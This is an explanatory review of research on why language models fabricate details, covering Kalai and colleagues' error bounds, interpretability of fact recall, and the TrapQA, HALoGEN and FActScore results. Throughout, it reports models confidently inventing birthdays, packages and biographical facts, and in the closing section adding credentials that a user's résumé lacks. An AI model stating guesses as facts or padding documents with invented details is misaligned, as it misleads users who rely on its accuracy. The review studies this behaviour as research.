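Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong. Three answers are too few to show a distribution, but they look more like draws from a broad prior than like one confident mistake. The overconfidence of a 44-million-parameter model may therefore not carry over to every large model. Even the small model was less confident about people outside the corpus than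 about people in it, so its probabilities gave some indication that an answer might be wrong.

### How a model combines the name with the kind of fact

Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of trained models, suggests how a model could supply the right kind of value for a name it doesn't know. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) used prompts like "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open 2.8-billion-parameter model. Before a model computes probabilities, it scores every possible next token. Each score is roughly a sum of contributions from the model's MLPs and its attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore measure which tokens each component promotes.

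They found that some components respond to the subject and others to the relation:

- **Subject heads** attend to "Colosseum" and promote facts about it, whatever the prompt asks for. One still promoted "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan is from.
- **Relation heads** attend to "country of" and promote many countries, almost regardless of the subject.
- **Mixed heads** do both.
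- **MLPs** promote many values of the requested kind, without favoring the correct one.

Most of these components can't find the answer alone, but the correct answer gets support from both sides. The table illustrates this with made-up scores for three candidates.

| Source of the score | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation ("country of") | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Subject ("Colosseum") | 3 | 0 | 3 |
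| Total | 6 | 3 | 3 |

A model converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which exaggerates differences, so Italy gets 91%. If the name were unfamiliar and added nothing to the scores, Italy and Spain would get 49% each and Rome 2%. The model would then almost certainly name a country, but its choice between Italy and Spain would be arbitrary.

That last step is an inference, because Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts for which the correct answer was among the model's ten most likely. They did not test unfamiliar names, and the overconfidence about strangers suggests that such names still contribute something. A separate signal that a name is familiar may also affect whether the model answers. Chughtai and colleagues add that relation heads may depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make the separation less clear.

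A relation is also narrower than a genre. The words "is in the country of" make it explicit that a country comes next, whereas a review page only implies a star rating through its layout and purpose. The slot claim would have a mechanism if the heading "Reviews" activated components that promote ratings, as "country of" activates components that promote countries. None of these experiments tests whether it does.

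Later work supports the separation between subject and relation, though the mechanism looks less tidy. *Beyond Importance* (2026) replaced a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another and measured how much this disturbed the output. For an early MLP layer, the disturbance fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the two prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject. This layer therefore mostly carries information about the relation, while a later attention layer mostly carries information about the subject.

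*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) finds that several layers can do the same part of the retrieval, so no single path through the model holds a fact. Where retrieval happens also varies between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), early attention layers in models based on Alibaba's Qwen contributed more at the end of the subject's name than MLPs did, contrary to earlier findings in other models.

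### When a known fact loses to a common association

The guesses described so far happen because a model lacks a fact. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied errors on facts that models can recall. Their test, TrapQA, includes 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a biographical paragraph that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model has to choose between the two, who are identified only by name. For example, a question might ask whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein fits the description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity. Einstein is so often associated with relativity that a model may choose him despite the "not".

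Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini's error rate may be artificially low because Gemini helped write the questions. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model got more than 3.4% wrong, so the hard part was retrieving and applying the relevant facts.

Hu and colleagues also asked about the decisive facts separately, with one question on each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, answered both questions correctly for 76% of the pairs, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. These mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. With more reasoning, its overall error rate fell from 23.9% to 6.2%.

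Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from strong associations between a scientist and a particular award, institution or field. They couldn't inspect the models' training data, so they don't know how common these associations were. A preference for famous names doesn't explain the errors, because every model made fewer errors on the 61% of questions where the wrong scientist was the more famous one than on the rest.

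TrapQA weakens the value claim's assumption that the model lacks the fact. A model may have stored a person's real university and still write a more typical one if the surrounding text favors it. In that case, the false detail wouldn't show that the fact was missing. TrapQA doesn't measure fabricated details, though, because both options are real people named in the question.

### From templates to web pages

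Web text is less regular than these corpora. Its wording varies more, its values are less evenly distributed, and some people appear far more often than others.

Freer wording seems to be the smallest problem. Allen-Zhu and Li had Llama rewrite template biographies in a more natural style, then trained models on each version together with questions and answers about half of the people. On questions about the other half, accuracy was 86.6% with the template biographies and 77.7% with the rewritten ones, although the model trained on the rewritten ones was larger.

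The signal for the kind of fact also appears in text that doesn't follow a template. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, gave models naturally worded sentences with the names blanked out and asked them to fill in the blanks. A simple classifier predicted the relation between the two names from the output of the attention heads just before the model wrote the second name. Choosing among five relations, it was right about 90% of the time in four models with between one and eight billion parameters. Its accuracy fell to about 65% when it could use only information from the first name, so the surrounding text supplied much of the signal. This shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose a value.

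A model that hasn't learned a fact can guess it correctly more often when some values are more common than others. Even in Allen-Zhu and Li's corpus, always guessing New York as the employer's city is right fairly often, because so many companies are there. On the web, a model without the fact would be right more than once in 67,200 guesses on attributes like this.

How unevenly people appear in the training data matters more. When Zucchet and colleagues made some people more common than others, the plateau became shorter, apparently because the model could build its recall mechanism using the common ones. In one run, 8,000 "celebrities" each appeared eight times as often as each of 120,000 other people. By the end of training, the model was confidently right about the celebrities but only about 50% accurate on the rest. Web text also mentions some people far more often than others, so a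 large model probably leaves the plateau early, while it still lacks most facts about obscure people. Its guesses about them would then come from the overconfident phase rather than the plateau.

Evidence from real pretraining is consistent with this account. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined checkpoints of OLMo, a model whose developers publish its training data and intermediate versions. The more often a fact appeared in the corpus, the more likely the model was to recall it, and this relationship appeared early in training. The model therefore learns different facts at different times, so a single plateau for the whole corpus is unlikely.

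*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) followed 160 well-known facts through 40 checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. The model first reached 80% accuracy on places, such as a country's capital, after about 105 billion tokens of training. For people's names, such as a film's director, it took about 293 billion. From around that time, the correct name was among the model's ten most likely candidates much more often than it ranked first. The attention heads changed in a similar order. At the first checkpoint, 94 of the 113 active heads contributed to all kinds of text in the prompts, while heads that specialized in one relation or one fact mostly appeared later.

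This only weakly supports the idea that models learn the kind of detail first. A shortlist that includes the director of *The Godfather* already reflects some knowledge of the film. The first checkpoint also came after 20 billion tokens, which is probably too late to see the model learn that directors are people.

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed synthetic biographies into FineWeb-Edu. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing from 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% or less of the mixture, but recall began to improve once the share passed about 30%. Longer training barely helped below that threshold. At 20%, recall stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times.

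Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A small model lowers its loss more by using its parameters for general web text than for individual birthdays, while larger models have room to store the biographies even when biographies make up a smaller share of the training data. The form of a biography takes far less capacity than 320,000 sets of facts, so the small models probably learned it anyway. A model of that size might never get past the plateau for obscure people, however long it trains.

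## Would models fabricate details if every training page were true?

Models trained on the synthetic biographies, which contain no false statements, still gave wrong dates for people they had never seen, so fabrication doesn't require false pages. But real web pages contain errors, and a model may have copied some of its false details from them. The theory of why true pages don't prevent fabrication is fairly well developed, but the evidence on how much models copy is more limited and comes mostly from one study.

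### Writers know things that models don't

A biographer usually looks up a birth date before writing it, but the finished page shows only the date, not the search. A model that imitates such pages learns to state a date at that point, whether or not it has the information the biographer had. The forum post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes this argument about behavior cloning, which means training a model to reproduce what human experts did, and treats prompting a pretrained model as a scaled-up version of it.

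The post puts the argument in one formula:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Here x is the text and h is something the writer knew but the model doesn't, such as the birth date. The sum runs over every possible h. Sampling text from P(x) is equivalent to first guessing h from P(h) and then writing as if the guess were an observed fact. If the model knows nothing about the person, P(h) is the genre prior. The formula therefore implies the value claim, at least for a model that predicts as well as its information allows. Real models can predict worse than that, as the small models' overconfident guesses about strangers showed.

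Predicting "unknown" where the training pages give a detail would raise a model's loss. Suppose biographies always give a date, but a model puts 90% of its probability on "date unknown" and spreads the other 10% over the dates in the usual proportions. Its loss on each date is then 3.3 bits higher (−log₂ 0.1) than if it had spread all its probability over the dates in those proportions, so training shifts probability back to the dates.

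The post calls such a model miscalibrated, while Kalai and colleagues argue that base models make errors because they are well calibrated. These claims are compatible because the post is about the wording of the model's output and Kalai and colleagues are writing about its probabilities. A model may give March 7 a probability of 1/365, which is about right for a stranger's birthday. But the software then picks one date, and the reader sees "born on March 7", the same wording someone who had checked would use.

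Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that the guess also distorts the model's next prediction. In their example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert, but with no information about where the prize is, correctly gives each box a probability of 1/2. In the records, though, the box the expert opened always held the prize. Once the model has picked a box at random, it therefore predicts a prize with probability 1, although the true probability is still 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The model uses its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which would be right only if the expert had made the choice.

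In a biography, one fabricated detail could lead to several more that agree with it. On a real page, the birth date is good evidence for the graduation year and the age at retirement, so a good predictor uses it. The model uses a birth date it has made up in the same way, even though that date isn't evidence of anything. A reader may then take the agreement between the details as a sign of accuracy.

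Ortega and colleagues correct the error by treating the model's own output as an intervention, meaning a choice that carries no information about its hidden causes. In the box example, this restores the probability of 1/2. The correction requires knowing what the expert knew, which is hard to specify for the whole web. The problem also shrinks when the context contains the hidden information, such as when a user pastes in the person's CV.

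Another forum post, *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift*, applies similar reasoning to language models. Its example is a physics professor who describes a method in a made-up field as the state of the art. A reader who has never heard of the field can still infer that the professor will keep treating the method as the state of the art. Training rewards models for inferences like this because someone outside the model wrote the text and probably knew the subject. The post gives this as one reason models are overconfident but doesn't measure how much it contributes.

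John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that post-training on true answers can also teach a model to fabricate. The Decoder reports his example, in which a model is trained to give the correct answer, "Solo", when asked the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. This teaches a model that already knows the film to state what it knows, but it teaches a model that doesn't know the film to answer anyway.

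Goldberg (2023), a longer written version of the argument, considers the possibility that the model just memorizes each question with its answer. That would do no harm, but developers want the training to carry over to new questions. If the model doesn't know the facts in the example answers, it learns to answer new questions without knowledge too. The people who write the example answers can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

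### Who writes web pages, and what gets lost from them

A collection of true pages can still give a misleading picture of how often people know things. The forum post *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating* gives the example of film reviews. When someone asks about a film online, people who have seen it reply, and people who haven't mostly say nothing. Every reply may be honest, but people who haven't seen the film are much rarer among those who reply than among those who read the question. In the talk *Aligning Massive Models*, Jacob Steinhardt likewise says that models often invent facts because people on the internet don't often say "I don't know".

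This argument resembles the genre explanation, since it predicts more fabrication in genres where uninformed people stay silent. The post's evidence is a handful of conversations in which ChatGPT wrote reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of fictional characters known for their honesty. Several commenters objected that a request for a review by Spock implies that Spock has watched the film, so the user is asking ChatGPT to invent its contents.

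Another of the post's examples avoids that objection. ChatGPT didn't make up details about a nonexistent website when asked about it directly, but did when asked to compare it with another nonexistent website. The author suggests that people who compare websites online nearly always know both. However, this example is only one conversation, and asking for a comparison also presupposes more strongly than a direct question that both sites exist.

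Web pages also lose material when they are processed into a corpus. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Beth Barnes describes "offscreen text hallucination", in which a model writes as if the prompt contained text that isn't there. Her example prompt contains only the title of a blog post, "The Future Of NLP", and a question about what the post says about the history of the field. The model answers that the post mentions rapid progress over the past few decades, then lists applications. Barnes thinks this happens partly because models have trained on documents whose text was in an embedded image or disappeared when software processed the page. Such a document can include a discussion of an article whose text is missing.

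One commenter said they would have taken the same prompt as a request to invent the post. Another doubted that this is a different kind of hallucination, since either way the model is guessing at a likely situation from incomplete information. Barnes gives no figures for how often training documents have such gaps.

Material lost in extraction could also weaken the genre explanation. Many sites display a rating as a row of star icons, and if the extraction software drops the icons, the training text contains a review with no rating. The software, as well as the reviewers, therefore affects how often reviews in the training text include a rating.

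### Writing true statements is harder than recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues assume that every training example is valid and prove a lower bound on how often a base model will produce errors. A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only reciting its training documents. Either would make it a poor model of language, so the bound needs a term that measures this failure.

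They compare writing with a classification task called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements are valid ones drawn from the training distribution, and half are plausible errors picked uniformly at random. For instance, "Mia Holdner's birthday is 4/1" might be valid and "Colin Merivale's birthday is 8/29" an error. Any language model can serve as the classifier. A statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold, and as an error otherwise.

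Without prompts, the bound is

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the proportion of Is-It-Valid statements that the model misclassifies.
- V is the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, so |V|/|E| is the ratio of their sizes. The threshold is 1/|E|.
- δ is the difference between p̂(A) and p(A), ignoring the sign. A is the set of statements that the model rates above the threshold, p̂(A) is how often the model writes one of them, and p(A) is how often the training distribution does.

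The bound follows from counting the classifier's two kinds of mistake. The two halves of the test have equal weight, so 2 · err_iiv equals the fraction of errors rated above the threshold plus the probability 1 − p(A) that a training statement falls below it. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/|E|, so the model writes such errors with probability at least equal to that fraction. The model also puts probability 1 − p̂(A) on statements below the threshold. At most |V|/|E| of this goes to valid statements, and the rest goes to errors. Adding the two error probabilities gives the bound, where δ is the gap between p(A) and p̂(A).

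A version with prompts has the same form and compares the possible answers to each prompt. Take questions about the birthdays of people missing from the corpus, and suppose that the training distribution always answers with a date. Each question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". A model without information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364. It therefore classifies every date as an error and is wrong on half the test. No answer is above the threshold, so δ is 0, and

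err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 99.5%.

The true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%, so the bound is close.

A model that always answers "I don't know" can avoid errors without violating the bound, because its δ is so large. "I don't know" is the only answer above the threshold, and the model always gives it while the training distribution never does, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. In a genre whose writers always supply a date, a model can avoid errors about strangers only by breaking that convention.

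Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining. They show that δ equals the slope of the loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled together. If the slope weren't zero, a simple rescaling would lower the loss, and training should already have made that change. They also point to OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A model doesn't need any knowledge to have a small δ, because one that gives every statement the same probability has a δ of 0.

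### The singleton rate, worked through for birthdays

The bound is more concrete for what Kalai and colleagues call arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern a model could learn. They define the singleton rate, sr, as the number of prompts that appear with an actual answer exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N.

A corpus might contain ten statements of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two obscure people's. Two of the ten statements are about people who appear only once, so the singleton rate (sr) is 20%. A method devised by Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate the probability that the next statement will be about someone new. When many people appear only once in a corpus, many others probably don't appear at all.

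A model can't know the birthdays of people it has never read about, so its error rate should be at least about sr. With a probability of 99% or more, every training method satisfies

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to prompt c, or 364 for a birthday. With an sr of 20%, a δ of 0 and 100 million training examples, the corrections are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the bound is 18%. With a million examples the second correction grows to 11.8 points, and the bound drops to 7.7%. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model does almost this well, with an error rate of at most about 20.1% in the larger case.

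The singletons are a way to estimate how many people are missing from the corpus, and the unavoidable errors are about those missing people. A model may well have memorized the singletons themselves. The error rate assumes that users ask about people as often as the corpus mentions them. If users ask more about obscure people, the rate will be higher.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved an earlier version without prompts or "I don't know" answers. That version uses a similar statistic, the number of statements that occur exactly once divided by the number of training documents. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) calls this the monofact rate.

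The three different wrong birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai look like the errors the theorem describes, but the theorem doesn't imply that a post-trained assistant like DeepSeek-V3 must guess. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to every other question and never hallucinate.

The forum post *Paper close reading* reports results from the same prompt on newer models in 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 replied that they didn't know. DeepSeek's default chat model still gave three wrong dates in a row, and it also invented one in reasoning mode. When the prompt explicitly offered the option of not knowing, the model said it didn't know in both modes. The missing fact alone therefore can't explain its wrong dates.

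### How far the bound applies

The theorem assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors when these assumptions fail.

The assumption that facts are random has the opposite effect. It makes every answer equally likely and every prompt independent, but real details often follow patterns. For instance, a model can guess a person's rough birth year from their first name. *Paper close reading* also expresses doubt that purely random facts are the main reason for hallucination, and raises the question of how the theory accounts for a model's limited capacity.

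The theorem's bound also depends on the number of possible answers, so it is much weaker for ratings than for birth dates. With half-star steps, there are only eight wrong ratings for any restaurant, so the first correction is 2/8, or 25 percentage points. If the singleton rate is 20%, the bound is negative and allows a model with no errors.

A model trained on a true corpus can also make errors because of its design, even when no facts are missing. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", it can't use "She" to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", because "She" is too far back. On an equal mix of such sentences with "She" and "He", it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

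Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine the assumptions of the earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala. The theorem's framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the corpus could have produced. For a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, anything that Wikipedia doesn't contain therefore counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework also assumes that, once the corpus is known, all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. This assumption fails for a model that has learned anything general about the world. Such a model can safely generate the statement that a particular village has fewer people than Tokyo, even if that statement never appeared in its training data.

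One form of the earlier bound also weakens as the corpus grows and eventually guarantees nothing, which left open the possibility that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava remove this limitation by using a simpler quantity they call innovation, the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training data. Under the same basic assumptions, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate. Because this holds even without calibration, the result is more relevant to assistants, which are often poorly calibrated. It still depends on the assumption about unseen statements.

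Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, objects that OpenAI's account of the research confuses generating fluent language with generating valid statements. Pretraining does reward only fluent language. But the objection doesn't undermine the proof, which uses validity only to count errors and doesn't assume that the model trains on validity labels. The objection is stronger against the informal summary that models hallucinate because they can't tell true statements from false ones. In the general bound, "can't tell" means only that a single cutoff on the model's output probabilities fails to separate them. A model could fail that test and still have an internal signal of which statements are doubtful.

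For the genre explanation, the bound's largest omission is the slot, meaning whether a response includes a given detail at all. The birthday question already asks for a date, so the theorem covers only which value the model gives. If the prompt is "Write a biography of Colin Merivale", the model can avoid giving a false birth date by leaving the date out, and the bound doesn't require it to include one. Kalai and colleagues extend their framework to open-ended prompts by counting any response with at least one falsehood as an error, but they don't model which details a response will contain. The bound thus supports a version of the value claim but provides no evidence for or against the slot claim.

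Genre can affect the theorem's singleton rate, because a page that says "date of birth unknown" doesn't count toward it. If one of the two obscure people in the ten-statement corpus had such a page, the rate would fall from 20% to 10%. Other things being equal, the theorem allows a lower error rate in genres whose writers often admit to gaps, such as biography, than in those whose writers rarely do, such as the press release. Testing this would require singleton rates for each genre.

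### How many false details did models copy?

Real models' training pages aren't all true, so copying could still account for many false details. The most direct evidence comes from HALoGEN, a test by Ravichander and colleagues with 10,923 prompts in nine tasks. They ran it on 14 models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama, and collected about 150,000 responses. Software split each response into small units, such as single facts or package names, and checked each unit against a reference source or with another language model.

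The table gives the average percentage of false or unsupported units in a response, excluding prompts that the model declined. The row for historical meetings instead gives the percentage of prompts for which the model failed to deny the meeting, because any description of such a meeting is false.

| Task | What the prompt asks for | GPT-4 (%) | Range for all 14 models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code packages | A Python program that uses packages | 4 | 0–7 |
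| Summarization | A summary of a news article | 3 | 2–70 |
| Simplification | A simpler version of a text | 5 | 5–47 |
| Biographies | A biography of a named person | 13 | 13–69 |
| Yes-or-no questions | An answer with a justification, such as whether 7411 is prime | 86 | 39–89 |
| Counting questions | A number and a list of the items counted | 63 | 63–94 |
| Scientific references | References that support a false claim | 33 | 33–78 |
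| Historical meetings | An account of a meeting between people whose lives never overlapped | 0 | 0–87 |
| Impossible lists | More items than actually exist | 65 | 65–92 |

Some low rates come with many refusals. GPT-4 answered only 48% of requests for references and 39% of requests for impossible lists. The rates also can't be used to rank genres by how much they increase fabrication, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the unit counted. A biography is full of facts about one person, while most of the packages in a program are popular ones that any model can name correctly.

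For some of the tasks, Ravichander and colleagues then searched training corpora for the source of the errors, which they sorted into three types:

- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the corpus, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** the corpus contained the false statement, or a true statement that becomes false out of context.
- **Type C:** the corpus contained neither, and the model overgeneralized.

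An error can be both Type A and Type B, since a corpus may contain the right and the wrong version of a fact.

Nonexistent software packages were often Type B. The proportion of invented names that appeared in a corpus ranged from 38% for OLMo (28 of 73) to 72% for Llama 3 70B (21 of 29). Across all eight models, the total was 176 of 367, or 48%. OLMo's figure, the lowest, is the only one based on a model's actual training data, because only OLMo has a public training corpus. For the other models, the researchers searched public corpora that may resemble the real ones: C4, a cleaned web crawl, for the Llama models, and OpenWebText for OpenAI's.

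A match doesn't prove that the model copied the name. One of the invented packages is called "container", a word that would appear in any large corpus. The researchers read some of the matching pages and found names that belonged to a module in someone's own project, a function inside another package, a discontinued package, or a program in a different language. Each name was correct on its page and became an error only when a model presented it as a Python package that anyone could install. Models would still make errors like these if every training page were true.

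Other invented names, such as "your_module", "yourapp" and "my_class", look like placeholders from programming tutorials, where readers know to substitute their own names. A model that writes "import your_module" is both copying a string and following a tutorial convention, so a corpus search can't separate the copying explanation from the genre explanation.

Three models (OLMo, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B) each invented 100 historical meetings. Few of these were Type B, because the two people's names rarely appeared in the same document. To look for Type A errors, the researchers checked whether the corpus gave both people's birth and death dates alongside their names, which would be enough to work out that they never met.

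These meetings are good evidence that models fabricate without copying, but weaker evidence about genre. The prompts asked about "the famous meeting" between, for example, Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt, so a model may have just accepted the premise. Type C is also a category for whatever the search fails to explain. A model might have combined statements from several documents, which a search for two names in one document would miss.

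The researchers analyzed 500 errors that six models made about US senators. The questions asked whether any senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and the right answer was always no. A model that answered yes and named a senator therefore got that person's education wrong. The correct college was often in the corpus, which makes these Type A errors. The question supplied the wrong college, so the error didn't require a genre prior.

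A smaller result from the news summaries fits the slot claim better. Among 100 errors by the models that did best at summarizing, 83 distorted the article and 17 added outside information. Eleven of those 17 came from OLMo, so the researchers examined 50 of OLMo's errors more closely. About 23 added outside information, and roughly seven of those additions concerned time. News stories usually include the time of events, much as basketball reports include streaks. For each addition they could trace, the researchers read ten relevant documents from the training corpus, and they found no source for any of these additions. Seven cases are very few, and ten documents are a tiny part of a corpus of three trillion tokens. But the model added dates that nobody had asked for and that the article didn't contain.

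## How accurate are models when they write biographies, reviews and press releases?

Researchers who measure factual errors in long texts often use biographies, because a biography is mostly a series of checkable statements and Wikipedia covers many of the people users might ask about. Résumés are also fairly easy to check if the researchers wrote the original facts themselves. Reviews and press releases are much harder, because no public record shows whether a customer's kettle leaked or whether an executive said the words attributed to her.

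### How FActScore checks a biography

A sentence in a biography can mix true and false information, so counting false sentences is too crude. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced a finer method that many later studies use. It splits a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and calculates the percentage that a reference source supports. For example, "Anna Weiss was an Austrian chemist born in 1931" contains three atomic facts about her nationality, profession and birth year. If Wikipedia supports the first two but gives a different year, the sentence scores 67%.

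Min and colleagues prompted three systems with "Tell me a bio of" followed by the name of each of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. The systems were OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT, and PerplexityAI, which combines a language model with a search engine. InstructGPT drafted a list of the atomic facts in each biography, and freelancers revised it. Other freelancers compared each fact with English Wikipedia and labeled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. A system's FActScore is the average percentage of supported facts in the biographies it wrote, excluding refusals.

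| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered (%) | 99.5 | 85.8 | 90.7 |
| Atomic facts per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| FActScore (%) | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |

These systems are long out of date, but the kinds of errors they made are still informative. About 14% of the facts in InstructGPT's biographies and 10% of those in ChatGPT's were irrelevant, mostly because they depended on an earlier unsupported fact. A model might credit an actor with a film she wasn't in and then describe the film. This fits the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence for what comes next. PerplexityAI had more irrelevant facts (16%) than unsupported ones (12%), but that was because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person.

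An unsupported fact isn't always false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts. For 13 of them, a single sentence on the Wikipedia page contradicted the claim. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in 2023, but the page gives 2020. Another seven conflicted only with the page as a whole, often because the page didn't mention them. One of these, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, could well be true. Three more were the annotators' own mistakes.

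### Which biographical details fail

The clearest pattern is that models are less accurate about rarer people. ChatGPT scored 80% on the people who appear most often in pretraining corpora and 16% on those who appear least often. Even PerplexityAI, which could search the web, did much worse on rare people.

All three systems also made more errors towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that this happens because biographies usually start with facts that the web repeats often, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones. The first reason involves genre as well as rarity, since the conventions of biography put the easiest details first.

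*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* breaks the errors down by kind of detail. Its English data are the biographies from HALoGEN, and its Chinese data are descriptions of 90 Wikipedia subjects, from obscure to very popular. Software picked out the names, numbers and dates in each atomic fact, and the researchers calculated what share of each kind of detail appeared in false facts. The share was especially high for numbers and dates, and also notable for people and artifacts (things people make).

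This method counts every detail in a false statement, including the correct ones. If a biography dates Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize to 1905, the error counts against "Marie Curie" as well as "1905". The figures therefore show which details tend to appear in false statements, not which details are wrong. A high error rate for dates is still plausible, because dates are hard to guess. But every explanation of fabrication predicts that, so it does little to support the genre explanation over the others.

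### Longer biographies contain more errors

A FActScore doesn't measure how many facts a model writes. Min and colleagues automated the checking to compare 12 models on biographies of 500 more people. Their software retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether they support each fact. For each of the three original systems, the best version of the software came within two percentage points of the score from human checkers.

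Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two of the 12 models, are based on Meta's LLaMA. Stanford researchers trained Alpaca further on text from InstructGPT, and Vicuna's developers used people's conversations with ChatGPT. Both models scored about 40%, but Alpaca wrote 17.4 facts per biography and Vicuna wrote 45.6, so roughly 10 of Alpaca's facts and 27 of Vicuna's were unsupported.

This comparison bears on the slot claim because the genre and the base model were the same. Genre may determine which kinds of detail can appear in a biography, but post-training strongly affected how many appeared.

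Model size also affects how many facts a model writes. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) tested Pythia, a family of base models that differ in size but share the same training text. They gave the models openings such as "The following is a bio of Harrison Ford", using 25 people from each of five levels of popularity. They used FActScore's method to count the true and false facts in what the models wrote. For the least popular people, larger models wrote more facts and more false ones. Smaller models more often repeated what they had already written.

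Post-training that rewards guessing can't explain these results, because Pythia models have had no post-training. The larger models were better at producing new details of the right kind.

This can be true even though Min and colleagues found that larger models in the same family are more accurate, because one study emphasizes the number of false claims and the other the percentage of supported ones. Suppose a small model makes 10 claims about someone and gets 4 right, while a large one makes 30 and gets 15 right. The large model has the better score (50% against 40%) but has made 15 false claims instead of 6.

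### Biographies by newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on FActScore's biography prompts for more recent models, though OpenAI has since replaced those models too. The grader was o3, which was also one of the models tested. One instance of o3 listed the claims in each biography. Other instances took the claims in batches of ten, searched the web and marked each claim true, false or unsure.

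The table gives the percentage of claims that were false, taken from two OpenAI charts, *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is for LongFact-Objects, a set of questions about specific people, places and other things.

| Model | Biographies, no web access | Biographies, web access | LongFact-Objects, no web access |
|---|---|---|---|
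| gpt-5-thinking | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| o3 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | – | 1.1 |

The difference between ChatGPT's 41.7% in 2023 and the 3.7% in 2025 reflects both better models and a more lenient test. In 2023, facts counted against the model if they were irrelevant or missing from Wikipedia, even if they were true. In 2025, OpenAI's grader could look for them anywhere on the web.

The comparison between o3 and GPT-4o is fairer because both had the same prompts and the same grader. o3, a reasoning model, is newer than GPT-4o, but its rate of false biographical claims was more than four times as high. Newer models are therefore not always more accurate when they write from memory. Part of the gap could reflect how much each model wrote, since a model can get a lower rate by writing short biographies with only the safest facts.

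### Résumés and reference letters

In a biography prompt, the user gives only a name. A user who asks for a better résumé also supplies the facts, so the model has to guess less, but models still add credentials that the user didn't list.

Takano (2026) wrote ten fictional résumés for *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring* and paired each with two job advertisements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote each résumé three times for each job, producing 60 versions. The prompt was an ordinary one that neither encouraged nor forbade invention. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash then compared each version with two lists, one of everything in the original résumé and one of plausible details that weren't in it.

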